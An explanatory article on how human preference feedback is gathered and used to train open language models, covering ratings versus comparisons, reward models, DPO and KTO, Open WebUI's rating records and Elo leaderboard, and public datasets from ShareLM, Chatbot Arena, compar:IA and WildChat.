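# Collecting and diversifying human preference feedback for training open language models

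## What is preference feedback, and how does it change a language model?

Preference feedback is evidence about which of a language model's answers people like. Developers collect it from raters, meaning anyone who judges an answer, including paid annotators, volunteers, and users who click a thumb icon in a chat window. They then train the next version of the model on those judgments. Companies with large chat services gather most of this feedback and keep it private. Developers of open language models have far less of it. An open model is one whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and train further.

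Suppose a user asks a chatbot why their bread came out dense, and the chatbot shows two answers. Answer A names the two most likely causes and explains how to tell them apart, while answer B lists eleven causes without ranking them. The user clicks on A. The software can store the question, both answers and the user's choice as a record. A preference dataset consists of many thousands of these records.

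### Why developers add preference training

In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining alone produces a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces the right name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers continue the same next-token training on requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to answer and then stop.

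Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, so someone has to supply good ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that many of the things users want cannot be written down as a target. For example, nobody has a formula for a funny reply. People can still recognise the funnier of two replies, and they find choosing easier than writing, so preference training uses their choices. It also works on whole answers instead of single tokens, and it shows the model what to avoid as well as what to copy.

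OpenAI established the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for instruction tuning and then rank the model's own outputs. Raters preferred the resulting InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. That comparison mixes the effect of the written answers with the effect of the rankings. A comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the written answers better isolates the effect of the rankings, and there raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time.

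### Ratings, comparisons, comments and behaviour

A rating is a judgment of one answer, such as a thumbs up or a score from 1 to 7. It suits ordinary chat, where the user sees only one answer. It gives the trainer some idea of whether the answer was good enough, but not of what a better answer would have looked like. Raters also use scales unevenly. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), about 80% of the 1-to-7 scores collected for a small model's answers were above the midpoint, which leaves little room to tell good from very good. The timing of ratings matters too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of one chat product often gave no thumbs up to a useful clarifying question and gave it to the final answer instead.

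In a pairwise comparison, a rater judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The rater doesn't have to decide what a score of 5 means, and small differences between the answers show up. But the comparison doesn't show how good either answer is. Both may be wrong, and most projects surveyed in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) gave raters no way to reject both.

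Ratings and comparisons are not interchangeable. Bansal and colleagues collected both for the same answers and found that, for human annotators, the order implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct comparison in 58% of cases. This figure somewhat overstates the conflict, because it counts every pair that received equal ratings but had a clear winner in the comparison, and the disputed answers tended to be close in quality. Still, some of the disagreement was substantive, since annotators gave higher ratings to fuller answers but favoured accuracy when they compared two answers side by side.

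Written comments carry more information than either. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted complaints and corrections from real conversations and asked models to revise the faulty answers with and without them. Seeing the comments raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. An AI judge scored the revisions, and its verdicts matched human ones only weakly on these conversations, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. A second test with planted errors, where the judge and humans agreed well, also showed gains. A harder problem is that many comments may apply only to the user who wrote them. A filter model classed only about 48% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then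 says it should be vegan has expressed a personal need, and generalising from that comment in training would make the recipe worse for others.

Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction drawn from what a user does or writes next, without anyone asking for a rating. The baker might copy answer A, rephrase the question, or write back that the loaf is still dense. Such evidence is plentiful and costs the user nothing, but its meaning is uncertain:

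- A satisfied user may never copy the answer, so silence is not a complaint, and some answers provoke reactions more readily than others whatever their quality (*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats both problems).
- A follow-up message may move the task forward instead of correcting the last answer, as *UPSHIFT* (2026) notes.
- Users often respond angrily when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. *WildReward* (2026), which sorts users' next messages into five levels of satisfaction, has to correct for this.

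Users' behaviour can reveal preferences that the text does not. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), models given only the question and the answers predicted users' choices with about 55% accuracy, barely better than a coin toss. Mouse and eye movements were more informative than answer length.

### From choices to scores

To train on comparisons, a developer has to convert "A beat B" into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every answer a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

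$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, which is roughly how often InstructGPT beat the model trained on written answers alone. A two-point gap gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same result as scores of −2 and −3.

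The formula uses one scale for all raters, so it can't distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency in each rater's choices. If 73 of 100 raters reliably prefer the short answer about bread and the other 27 reliably prefer the long list, the fitted gap is one point. The gap would be the same if all 100 shared the same taste and each chose the short answer 73% of the time.

Raters can't score every answer a model might write, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For each recorded comparison, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's choice. The error is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training lowers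 the average error over the whole preference dataset, excluding ties because they have no winner.

Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by having each rater rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Their reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the raters they were trained on, and about 70% of those made by other raters. Two raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

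### Raising the reward without drifting too far

The developer now adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Pushing for the score alone would be a mistake, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has seen. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

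Here *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and the weight β sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. In the original method, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

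*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and A scores one point higher. If β is 1, the trained model favours A by 2.7 to 1, which matches the raters' split of 73 to 27. If β is 0.1, it favours A by about 22,000 to 1, so a low β is one way training can amplify a majority's preference.

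Rafailov and colleagues also used this solution to remove the reward model. Read backwards, the same equation expresses an answer's score through the probabilities of the two language models: the score is β times log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to one prompt share that term, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model straight on preferred answers *y_w* and rejected answers *y_l* by minimising

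$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as before. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger where the model currently has the two in the wrong order. The developer has no second model to train and no answers to generate along the way. This simplicity mattered to groups with small budgets. Lambert recounts that DPO spread among open developers in late 2023, once they found that it needed a lower learning rate.

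### Learning from a single thumb

DPO needs pairs, and most chat windows yield lone thumbs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, offer a way to use them. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO applies the idea to each answer separately. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the value of an answer as

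$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{for a thumbs up}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{for a thumbs down}\end{cases}$$

and training raises the average value. In this formula *r* is log(π/π_ref), the amount by which the model has become more likely to write that answer since training began. The reference point *z₀* is the model's average drift from the starting model. A liked answer therefore has to gain more than answers in general have gained, and a disliked one has to fall behind. The curve flattens at both ends, so the model gains little by pushing further on an answer that it already strongly favours. The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer compensate when one kind of thumb is much rarer.

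In tests on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, and it still matched DPO with up to 90% fewer liked examples. The main comparison split each existing preference pair into one good and one bad example. The results are good evidence that training can work without pairs, but weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat window, which come only from users who choose to give them.

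### Why open developers lack this feedback

A company that runs a chat model on its own servers receives every prompt, retry and thumbs-up or thumbs-down from its users. OpenAI took most of the prompts for InstructGPT from people using its public test interface, after repeatedly notifying them that it might train on their data. It has since shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they prefer. When people download a model and run it on, say, a laptop or a university server, its developers receive none of this data. Open-source interfaces such as Open WebUI have rating buttons, but the ratings go to whoever runs the installation, not to the people who trained the model.

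Buying the judgments instead is expensive. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human judgment at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, compared with less than a cent for one from an AI model. Lambert also describes a contract of about half a million dollars as small. The default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Many open projects rely on AI feedback for this reason. It is cheap and consistent, but its errors all go in the same direction, while human errors are more random. Large companies still regard human data as a major advantage, and Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

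The first difficulty for open developers is capturing feedback, because an interface has to record each judgment together with the prompt and the answers the user saw. Pooling feedback from several people, installations or projects into one dataset raises questions of consent and licensing. It also raises a technical problem, because preference training works best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one model's answer is therefore less useful to the developer of another.

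Collecting diverse feedback remains difficult, and a larger dataset does not by itself solve the problem. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" a model learns, while most end users have little say. Over 96% of the prompts Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used were in English, and they described their model as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

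## How does an open-source chat interface record a rating?

Open WebUI is a free chat program that people install on their own computer or server. Its developers, Baek, Hussain and colleagues (2025), explain in *Open WebUI* that they borrowed ChatGPT's look but let users choose the model, which can run on the same machine or on a company's servers. Users can also put one question to several models at once and give any answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. The developers built the rating system mainly to help teams find out which model suits them, with training as a later goal, and these priorities explain several oddities in the records.

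Suppose the baker with the dense loaf sends the question to three models at once, here called Alder, Birch and Cedar. The baker likes Alder's answer and clicks the thumbs-up icon.

### From click to database

The click sends a request to the server that runs Open WebUI. The request contains the rating, some details of where in the conversation it belongs, and a copy of the conversation. The server adds a random identifier, the baker's account identifier and the time, then stores everything as one row in a database table. The code of Open WebUI gives that row these parts:

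| Part of the record | Field | Value after the baker's click |
|---|---|---|
| Row | `id` | a random identifier for the record |
| Row | `user_id` | the baker's account |
| Row | `type`, `version` | the kind of feedback, and a version number that starts at 0 |
| Row | `created_at`, `updated_at` | the time of the click |
| `data` | `rating` | 1 (a thumbs down is −1) |
| `data` | `model_id` | Alder |
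| `data` | `sibling_model_ids` | Birch, Cedar |
| `data` | `reason`, `comment` | empty, unless the baker explains the rating |
| `meta` | `arena` | false |
| `meta` | `chat_id`, `message_id` | identifiers of the conversation and of Alder's answer |
| `meta` | `tags` | baking |
| `snapshot` | `chat` | the whole conversation at that moment |

Open WebUI's *Evaluation* defines a sibling response as any other answer to the same user message. It can come from a second model or from a regeneration, where the user asks for the answer again.

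These fields come from a copy of the code that contains an example dated January 2026, and the program has changed a lot since then. Version 0.13.0, released on 3 November 2026, changed the database structure, although Releasebot's *Open WebUI Release Notes* (2026) list no change to ratings in that version. Anyone writing software that uses these fields should check them against the version they run.

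The list of siblings names models but leaves out their answers, which are needed for training. If the baker had asked Alder twice, the list would contain Alder's name but wouldn't show which text lost. To recover the texts, a developer has to find the rated message in the snapshot and then look for the other answers to the same question. The snapshot is therefore the most valuable part of the record for training. It is also the most sensitive, because it contains everything the baker wrote earlier in the chat, including messages unrelated to bread.

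The program saves a new snapshot of the chat with every rating, so ten ratings in one long chat produce ten overlapping copies. If a developer trained on whole chats without removing the overlap, the training data would include that chat's opening ten times.

If the baker later switches to a thumbs down, the server overwrites the old data and changes the `updated_at` time. The two times then differ, but the earlier rating is lost. If the baker rates Alder's answer before asking for another, the original record lists no sibling unless the interface later sends an update.

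Ratings are not anonymous within an installation. The code that lists feedback for administrators joins each rating to the rater's name and email address, so when employees rate their company's chatbot, its administrators can see who gave each rating.

### Rating with and without the models' names

In ordinary use, people pick a model by name and rate its answers whenever they like. The name may sway their ratings, since someone who has heard great things about Birch may judge its answer more kindly. Public sites known as arenas avoid this by showing visitors answers from two unnamed models and asking for a vote. Open WebUI has a local version of this.

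An administrator sets up an "arena model", which is a list of models. owui_client's *evaluations*, the documentation of an independent library for controlling Open WebUI from scripts, describes it as a virtual model that appears in the menu beside the real ones. For each message a user sends to it, the program picks a model from the list at random. The list includes every model on the installation by default, and the administrator can name models to include or leave out. The program removes duplicates because a model listed twice would get twice its share of the messages.

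Even with the models' names hidden in arena mode, a rating can affect the local ranking only if there is another answer to the same prompt, so the user has to regenerate the answer or compare several side by side. If regeneration draws from the same list again, it may pick the same model. With four models in the list, that would happen a quarter of the time, and the comparison would not show which model is better.

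The `arena` field marks ratings from this mode, but the leaderboard appears to ignore it. The function that loads records for the leaderboard fetches only the `data` part, and the arena flag is in `meta`. Blind ratings would then count the same as ratings from people who could see every name. A developer who exports the full records can, and probably should, separate the two.

### How one thumb moves the leaderboard

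The leaderboard ranks the models on one installation, and only administrators can see it. Open WebUI added it in October 2024 with *open-webui 0.3.33* (2024). It uses Elo ratings, the system chess federations use to rank players. An Elo rating changes only when one player beats, loses to or draws with another, so the leaderboard cannot use a thumbs up for Alder in a chat where no other model answered.

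With siblings present, a single thumb settles several matches at once. Open WebUI scores a thumbs up as a win over every sibling and a thumbs down as a loss to every sibling. The user never has to mark the siblings themselves. For each match, the Elo system first computes how likely a win was and then adjusts the rating by the surprise:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}} \qquad\qquad R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

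*R_A* and *R_B* are the two ratings before the match, *E_A* is A's expected score, and *S_A* is A's actual score, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Elo also allows half a point for a draw, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't record one. The constant *K* sets how far one result can move a rating. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, where a gap of 174 Elo points equals a gap of one point between two reward-model scores.

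Open WebUI's guide gives neither *K* nor the starting rating. The figures below assume a starting rating of 1,000 and *K* = 32, the default in vLLM Semantic Router, another open-source project that uses live feedback to update Elo ratings of language models.

Alder and Birch both start at 1,000, so each has an expected score of 0.5. Alder wins and gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points, and Birch loses 16. If Birch had started at 1,200, Alder's expected score would have been 0.24, and it would have gained 24 points for the same win. If Birch, the favourite, had won, it would have gained only 8.

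The baker's click also counts as a win over Cedar. If the program calculates both matches from the starting ratings, Alder ends on 1,032 and the other two on 984 each. One click has counted as two votes, and a rating on a response with five siblings would count as five. People who compare many models at once therefore have more influence on the ranking than people who compare two.

The order of the matches also affects the ratings. If Alder beats Birch and Birch then beats Alder, each has one win, but Birch finishes about three points ahead because it had the lower rating when it won. A difference of that size means nothing, and on an installation with a few dozen ratings, much larger differences may not mean much either.

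When both answers come from the same model, the rating gain and loss cancel out, but the model's win and loss counts each rise by one.

Open WebUI also charts each model's daily wins and losses, using a different rule. Its code counts every thumbs up as a win and every thumbs down as a loss, with or without a sibling. Only the model that received the thumb gets an entry, so an administrator can't read the chart as a record of head-to-head results. A model that people like but never compare with another could show forty wins on the chart without moving on the leaderboard. The baker's click adds a win to Alder's chart but no loss to Birch's or Cedar's.

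Topic tags let administrators re-rank the models for one kind of work, such as technical support. Open WebUI tags chats automatically and advises users to add tags by hand when the automatic ones are wrong.

### From one thumb to two training pairs

A developer can turn the baker's record into pairs of preferred and rejected answers for DPO in four steps:

1. Export the records with their snapshots, and keep those with a rating of 1 or −1.
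2. Find the rated message in the snapshot by its identifier. The conversation that led to it, up to and including the question about bread, becomes the prompt.
3. Collect the other answers to that question.
4. After a thumbs up, write one pair for each sibling, with the rated answer as the preferred one. After a thumbs down, write the same pairs the other way round.

The baker's click yields two pairs:

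| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did my bread come out dense? | Alder's | Birch's |
| Why did my bread come out dense? | Alder's | Cedar's |

A full ranking of the three answers would have added a third pair, Birch against Cedar. The thumb leaves that one open.

The conversion assumes that the baker read all three answers and thought Alder's was the best, but nothing in the record confirms this. Open WebUI writes nothing to the sibling messages, so an answer the baker read and disliked looks the same as one the baker never read.

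The resulting error can be large. Suppose that Alder and Birch are equally good and that Alder's answer always appears in the first column. Half of the raters read both answers and split evenly between them. The other half read only the first column and give it a thumbs up. Alder then receives 75 of every 100 thumbs up. The Bradley–Terry model turns that split into a gap of 1.1 points, all of it due to where the answers appeared on the screen.

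The assumption is even less reliable for a thumbs down. If all three answers were wrong and the baker gave only Alder's a thumbs down, the conversion would label the other two wrong answers as preferred. If someone gives both Alder and Birch a thumbs up, each of the two records lists the other model among the losers, and the resulting pairs contradict each other. Open WebUI asks users to upvote only the answer they believe is best.

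Developers can avoid many of these errors by discarding some data. The strictest rule keeps a pair only when the user gave one answer a thumbs up and its sibling a thumbs down. This ensures that the user judged both answers, but few users are likely to rate both. A looser rule also accepts regenerations, because a user who asks for a second answer has usually seen the first. The record has no named field that distinguishes regenerations from answers shown side by side, but a sibling from the same model is probably a regeneration.

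Another reason to keep same-model pairs is that Alder's own answers are the most useful for training Alder, even though these pairs don't contribute to the leaderboard. The leaderboard requires comparisons between different models, so a team that encouraged users to make them would collect fewer same-model pairs.

### What a lone thumb is good for

Many ratings in everyday chat probably have no sibling, since people often ask one model a question and move on. KTO, which needs no pairs, can use these ratings as they are. It can also use the baker's thumbs-up without any assumption about Birch and Cedar. The record then supplies one liked answer instead of two pairs, which looks like less information, but all of it comes from the baker's own rating. A cautious developer might treat every side-by-side rating this way unless the user had also rated the siblings.

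A simpler option is to train only on the liked answers, using them as examples, as in instruction tuning. Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracking what AI applications do, lets developers filter stored answers by quality score and export the best ones in a format ready for training (Langfuse, *Fine-Tuning*). This method discards every thumbs down. It also teaches the model to imitate whichever model wrote the liked answers, which may not be what the developer wants.

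Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on their own can also help a company spot problems with a model. Portkey, which sells monitoring tools for AI applications, publishes a script that copies ratings out of Open WebUI. The script joins the chat and message identifiers into one label, stores each thumb as 1 or −1 and discards any other value. It passes on the comment, the tags and the user's identifier, but not the text of the conversation. A company could use these records to notice that users rated a model lower after an update, but it could not train a model on them because they lack the question and the answer.

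### Who can get at the records

Arena models are off until an administrator turns them on, and rating data stay on the installation unless someone opts in to sharing. Someone who runs the program on a laptop has the complete ownership of their data that Baek and colleagues attribute to local storage. On a university or company server, however, the records are stored on the operator's machine, and the operator decides what happens to them.

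According to owui_client, only an administrator can export everyone's ratings in full. Ordinary users can fetch and delete their own ratings, but the code returns these records without the conversation snapshot. A volunteer who wanted to donate ratings to an open project would therefore have to retrieve the conversations separately or ask the administrator for help.

An administrator can also turn off ratings. Set-up instructions from Dartmouth (2025) include disabling message rating, arena models and community sharing. One university's settings are little evidence of how common this is, but they do mean that nobody can estimate the amount of feedback from the number of installations.

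Open WebUI intends the snapshots to help people fine-tune their own models, but its guide still describes that feature as under development. For now, the program saves the snapshots, and whoever exports them has to convert them into training data. Open WebUI has also opened a waitlist for a scheme that would pay users for conversations they choose to share.

ChatUI, an open-source interface from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, offers a more direct route to the people who train models. An older Hugging Face settings file includes a switch that lets users share their conversations with the model's authors. The switch is off by default, but another Hugging Face copy of the file lists it as on in the sample settings for HuggingChat, the company's public chat site. With the switch on and the user's agreement, a developer could receive conversations from people who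 had never downloaded the model. The switch's description doesn't mention ratings, though, and without them the developer would have to judge from users' next messages whether they had liked the answers.

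## How do conversations and ratings reach a shared dataset?

The baker's thumbs-up is stored in someone's database. Before other developers can train on it, someone has to put the rating and the conversation where they can download them. Users can do this themselves with a plug-in or a share button, or a website can offer free use of models and keep what its visitors type. Websites have collected far more data than volunteers have contributed, but not all of that data is public.

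### Copying chats from the browser

A browser plug-in can collect chats from several sites, because it reads the conversation off the web page and needs no help from the company behind the site. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes one for Chrome. At publication, the plug-in worked with ChatGPT, ChatUI and Gradio, a tool for putting model demos online.

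Users install the ShareLM plug-in and accept its terms, without creating an account. The plug-in then saves each conversation, along with any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, on the user's computer for 24 hours before uploading them. During that time, the user can look through recent chats, rate them, delete any that should stay private, or publish them all at once. A banner at the top of the page shows when recording is on and has a button to pause it. An optional form asks for age, country and gender, which helps researchers study how users differ.

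The delay matters because, although contributors can ask the team to remove a published conversation, anyone who downloaded an earlier release still has it.

On ChatUI sites, users can rate each answer as they go. Elsewhere they can rate only the conversation as a whole. A thumbs down for a conversation with eight answers doesn't show which answer the user disliked, so it is much harder to train on.

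The ShareLM collection contains over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models. Most come from existing public datasets, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues merged into one format. One of these, WildChat, has over a million conversations. The researchers do not say how many conversations came through the plug-in, but they acknowledge that it still had few users. The shared format has a field for feedback, which is empty where the original project did not ask for any.

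Ten people tried the ShareLM plug-in for the researchers. Nine gave installation the highest score, and half used the pop-up window to rate or delete a chat. The trial is decent evidence that ShareLM is easy to use, but it can't show whether people would install it without being asked or leave it running for a year. The participants also rated their own use of open models at 2.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time), so even willing contributors might have few chats with open models to share.

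ShareGPT, an earlier plug-in that worked only with ChatGPT, gathered over 400,000 conversations even though users had to press a button to share each one. Only 90,000 of those conversations had reached a public dataset when ShareGPT's API closed. Collective Cognition, a similar platform for ChatGPT conversations, is also inactive. Publishing often limits how much can be lost if a service that holds the only copy of the conversations shuts down.

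Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that whoever serves the model can collect chats more easily, because they don't have to persuade each user to install anything.

### Chatbot Arena: many votes, few of them public

Researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego opened Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors get free use of models they might otherwise have to pay for. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors first had to accept terms of use that let the team publish the data. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

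For training, these votes avoid two weaknesses of Open WebUI's records, because the voter picks a winner explicitly and can reject both answers.

LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, at first published much of what it collected. Its *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (July 2023) made 33,000 conversations with votes public, when the site had about 53,000 votes in all. LMSYS cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for its Llama 2 model, and noted that Meta's data were not available.

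As the site grew, its operators revised their data-sharing promises several times. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024) promised to periodically share 20% of the votes, along with the prompts and answers. LMArena's later *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, but only some of the prompts and answers. Outsiders could recompute the ranking from the votes alone, but they would need the prompts and answers to train a model.

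The July 2025 release did include the texts. LMArena (2025) published 140,000 conversations from the text arena, dated 17 April to 25 July. Each row holds one vote, both models' conversations and the result, so a developer could turn a row with a clear winner directly into a DPO pair. However, visitors could now continue a conversation after voting. The site passed the winning answer to two newly chosen models as context, so in later rounds a model may be continuing from another model's answer. About 70% of votes came from the first round, and a developer who wants clean comparisons can keep only those.

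By then the project had become a company. It began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, according to Arena's (2026) list of announcements. In *$100M in eight months*, published in June 2026, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported over 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. At most about one conversation in eight therefore produced a vote, partly because Arena also lets visitors chat with a single model, where there is nothing to vote on.

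The 140,000 conversations released in July 2025 equal about 0.2% of those 82 million votes. This comparison understates the public share, because there have been other releases and the 82 million votes also cover images, video and code. But even ten releases of that size would be less than 2% of the total.

Arena's present commitments to release data are vague. In its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promises to release only "a fraction of the data". It also states in its *FAQ* that it does not release full conversation logs, although the July 2025 dataset contained them. The FAQ lists prompts, voting outcomes and model pairings as the available data. If future releases follow that description, open developers will not get the models' answers. In 2026 Arena also published the complete history of its leaderboards, but this contains models' scores,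 not conversations or individual votes.

Companies that test unreleased models on the site receive conversation data to help them improve those models. Developers of open models can also take part. However, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a review of two million matchups and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, found that a handful of providers had disproportionate access to data and private testing.

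Arena gives privacy and methodology as its reasons for holding back full logs. The methodological reason is plausible, since a developer could train on published prompts to climb the leaderboard. The data's commercial value may also explain why Arena publishes less, since the timing fits and the *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) allows the company to earn revenue from what users type. Whatever the cause, people who vote on Arena today can't assume that open developers will receive their votes.

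### A government arena that publishes most of its votes

The French government runs an arena mainly to produce open data. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate set it up to make French-language data available for training. The arena opened to the public in October 2024, and its first version reused Chatbot Arena's published code.

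Visitors tick a box to agree that their data can be reused, and can then start typing without an account. They see two unnamed answers side by side and can react to single messages, vote on the whole conversation, or do both. Afterwards the site shows which models wrote the answers and estimates how much energy each one used. Visitors get free access to 104 models, as of February 2026, and learn how models differ, but they receive no payment, ranking or badge.

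By 7 February 2026, compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French, and more than 250,000 votes, though in one place Termignon and colleagues seem to include reactions to single messages in the vote count. Arena has roughly 300 times as many votes, but compar:IA publishes nearly all of its data, in separate datasets of conversations, votes and reactions. A privacy filter removes about 5% of conversations. The public therefore gets more votes from compar:IA than from Arena's July 2025 release, although some models' terms forbid training on their answers.

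Schools and universities account for much of the use. PIX, a national platform for digital skills, has made compar:IA part of its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site this way in 2026. One vote from each student would increase the total about sevenfold. They also regard the absence of rewards as a sign that the votes reflect spontaneous interest. This reasoning is less convincing for classroom votes, because students doing an exercise set by a teacher are not voting entirely by choice.

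Much less is known about what people do with the data. On Hugging Face, 778 people had requested access to the datasets. Anyone can also download copies from the government's data portal without requesting access, so the number of users may be higher. In October 2025 the team surveyed people who had requested access, and 25 replied. Eight of them mainly used the data to train models, while others used it for research or for evaluating models. That is too few replies to estimate how common training is, and they don't show that the data improved any model. Termignon and colleagues say that reporting of reuse is limited, particularly by companies.

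Collection looks fairly secure for now. The site first ran on credits donated by companies including Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it now pays for the models itself and depends on continued public funding. Since November 2025, the team has adapted the interface to other languages, and it plans to publish data from other countries, beginning with Denmark.

### Free access in exchange for logs

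Some projects collect conversations without asking for votes. *WildChat* (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let the researchers collect the transcripts. According to Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset's website, they ran two chatbots on Hugging Face's servers, one with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other with GPT-4, and users needed no account. They collected a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns. Chatbot Arena had about a quarter as many votes in January 2024 as WildChat has conversations.

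A website that asks only for permission gathers more conversations, probably because visitors have less to do. But WildChat's transcripts contain no ratings or choices between answers. A developer who wants preference data can look for implicit feedback in users' next messages, or generate new answers to the prompts with the model in training and pay raters to compare them. The second option costs more, but it yields comparisons of the model's own answers.

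Shared data can also be out of date. *sharetrawl* (2026), a collection last updated in September 2026, estimates that public chat datasets run 6 to 12 months behind live use. The lag is longer for WildChat, whose latest version ends in July 2025, about 14 months before that update. Users' requests change as models improve, so a developer who trains on old conversations may be teaching a model to handle requests that people no longer make.

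Each week, sharetrawl adds conversations that people have made public through share links. It had 244,484 of them from nine chat platforms. The people in these conversations did not submit them to the dataset and get nothing from it. Many may have wanted only to show an answer to a friend, and may not know that the dataset exists.

### Sharing from private installations

None of these projects collects the ratings stored in private installations of Open WebUI. A 2024 workshop paper, *Designing an open-source LLM interface and social platforms*, proposed a way to pool them. Users would opt in to sending their chat logs to a common store. Software would first compare the models using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and regenerated answers. Groups with relevant expertise, such as doctors, lawyers or programmers, would then judge the chats without knowing which model had answered, and tell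 developers whether they wanted more of that kind of behaviour. Other volunteers, called data auditors, would vote contributions up or down for quality and ethics. The result would be curated training datasets.

The paper describes early research and does not settle how to motivate people to take part. It suggests badges, leaderboards and public recognition, and warns that the data would be too sparse to use without enough participants.

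Open WebUI now lets people rate models as a whole on its community website, and installations can opt in to sharing usage statistics. In its *Community Newsletter, January 28th 2026* (2026), the company warned that those statistics came from a small, self-selected group, partly because it had not widely promoted the feature. Chat logs reveal more about a person than usage statistics do, so recruiting people to share full conversations would probably be harder. Open WebUI's announcements up to 19 November 2026 do not mention a shared pool of conversations.

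A smaller version does exist as an add-on for Public AI, a chat site that runs on Open WebUI. *The OpenWebUI Action MVP* describes how it works. After finishing a chat, the user clicks a button, sees exactly what will be shared, can add feedback, and confirms. The add-on then proposes the addition to a public dataset on Hugging Face by opening a pull request, which anyone can inspect and discuss. The user chooses the licence and whether to appear under a username, a pseudonym or anonymously.

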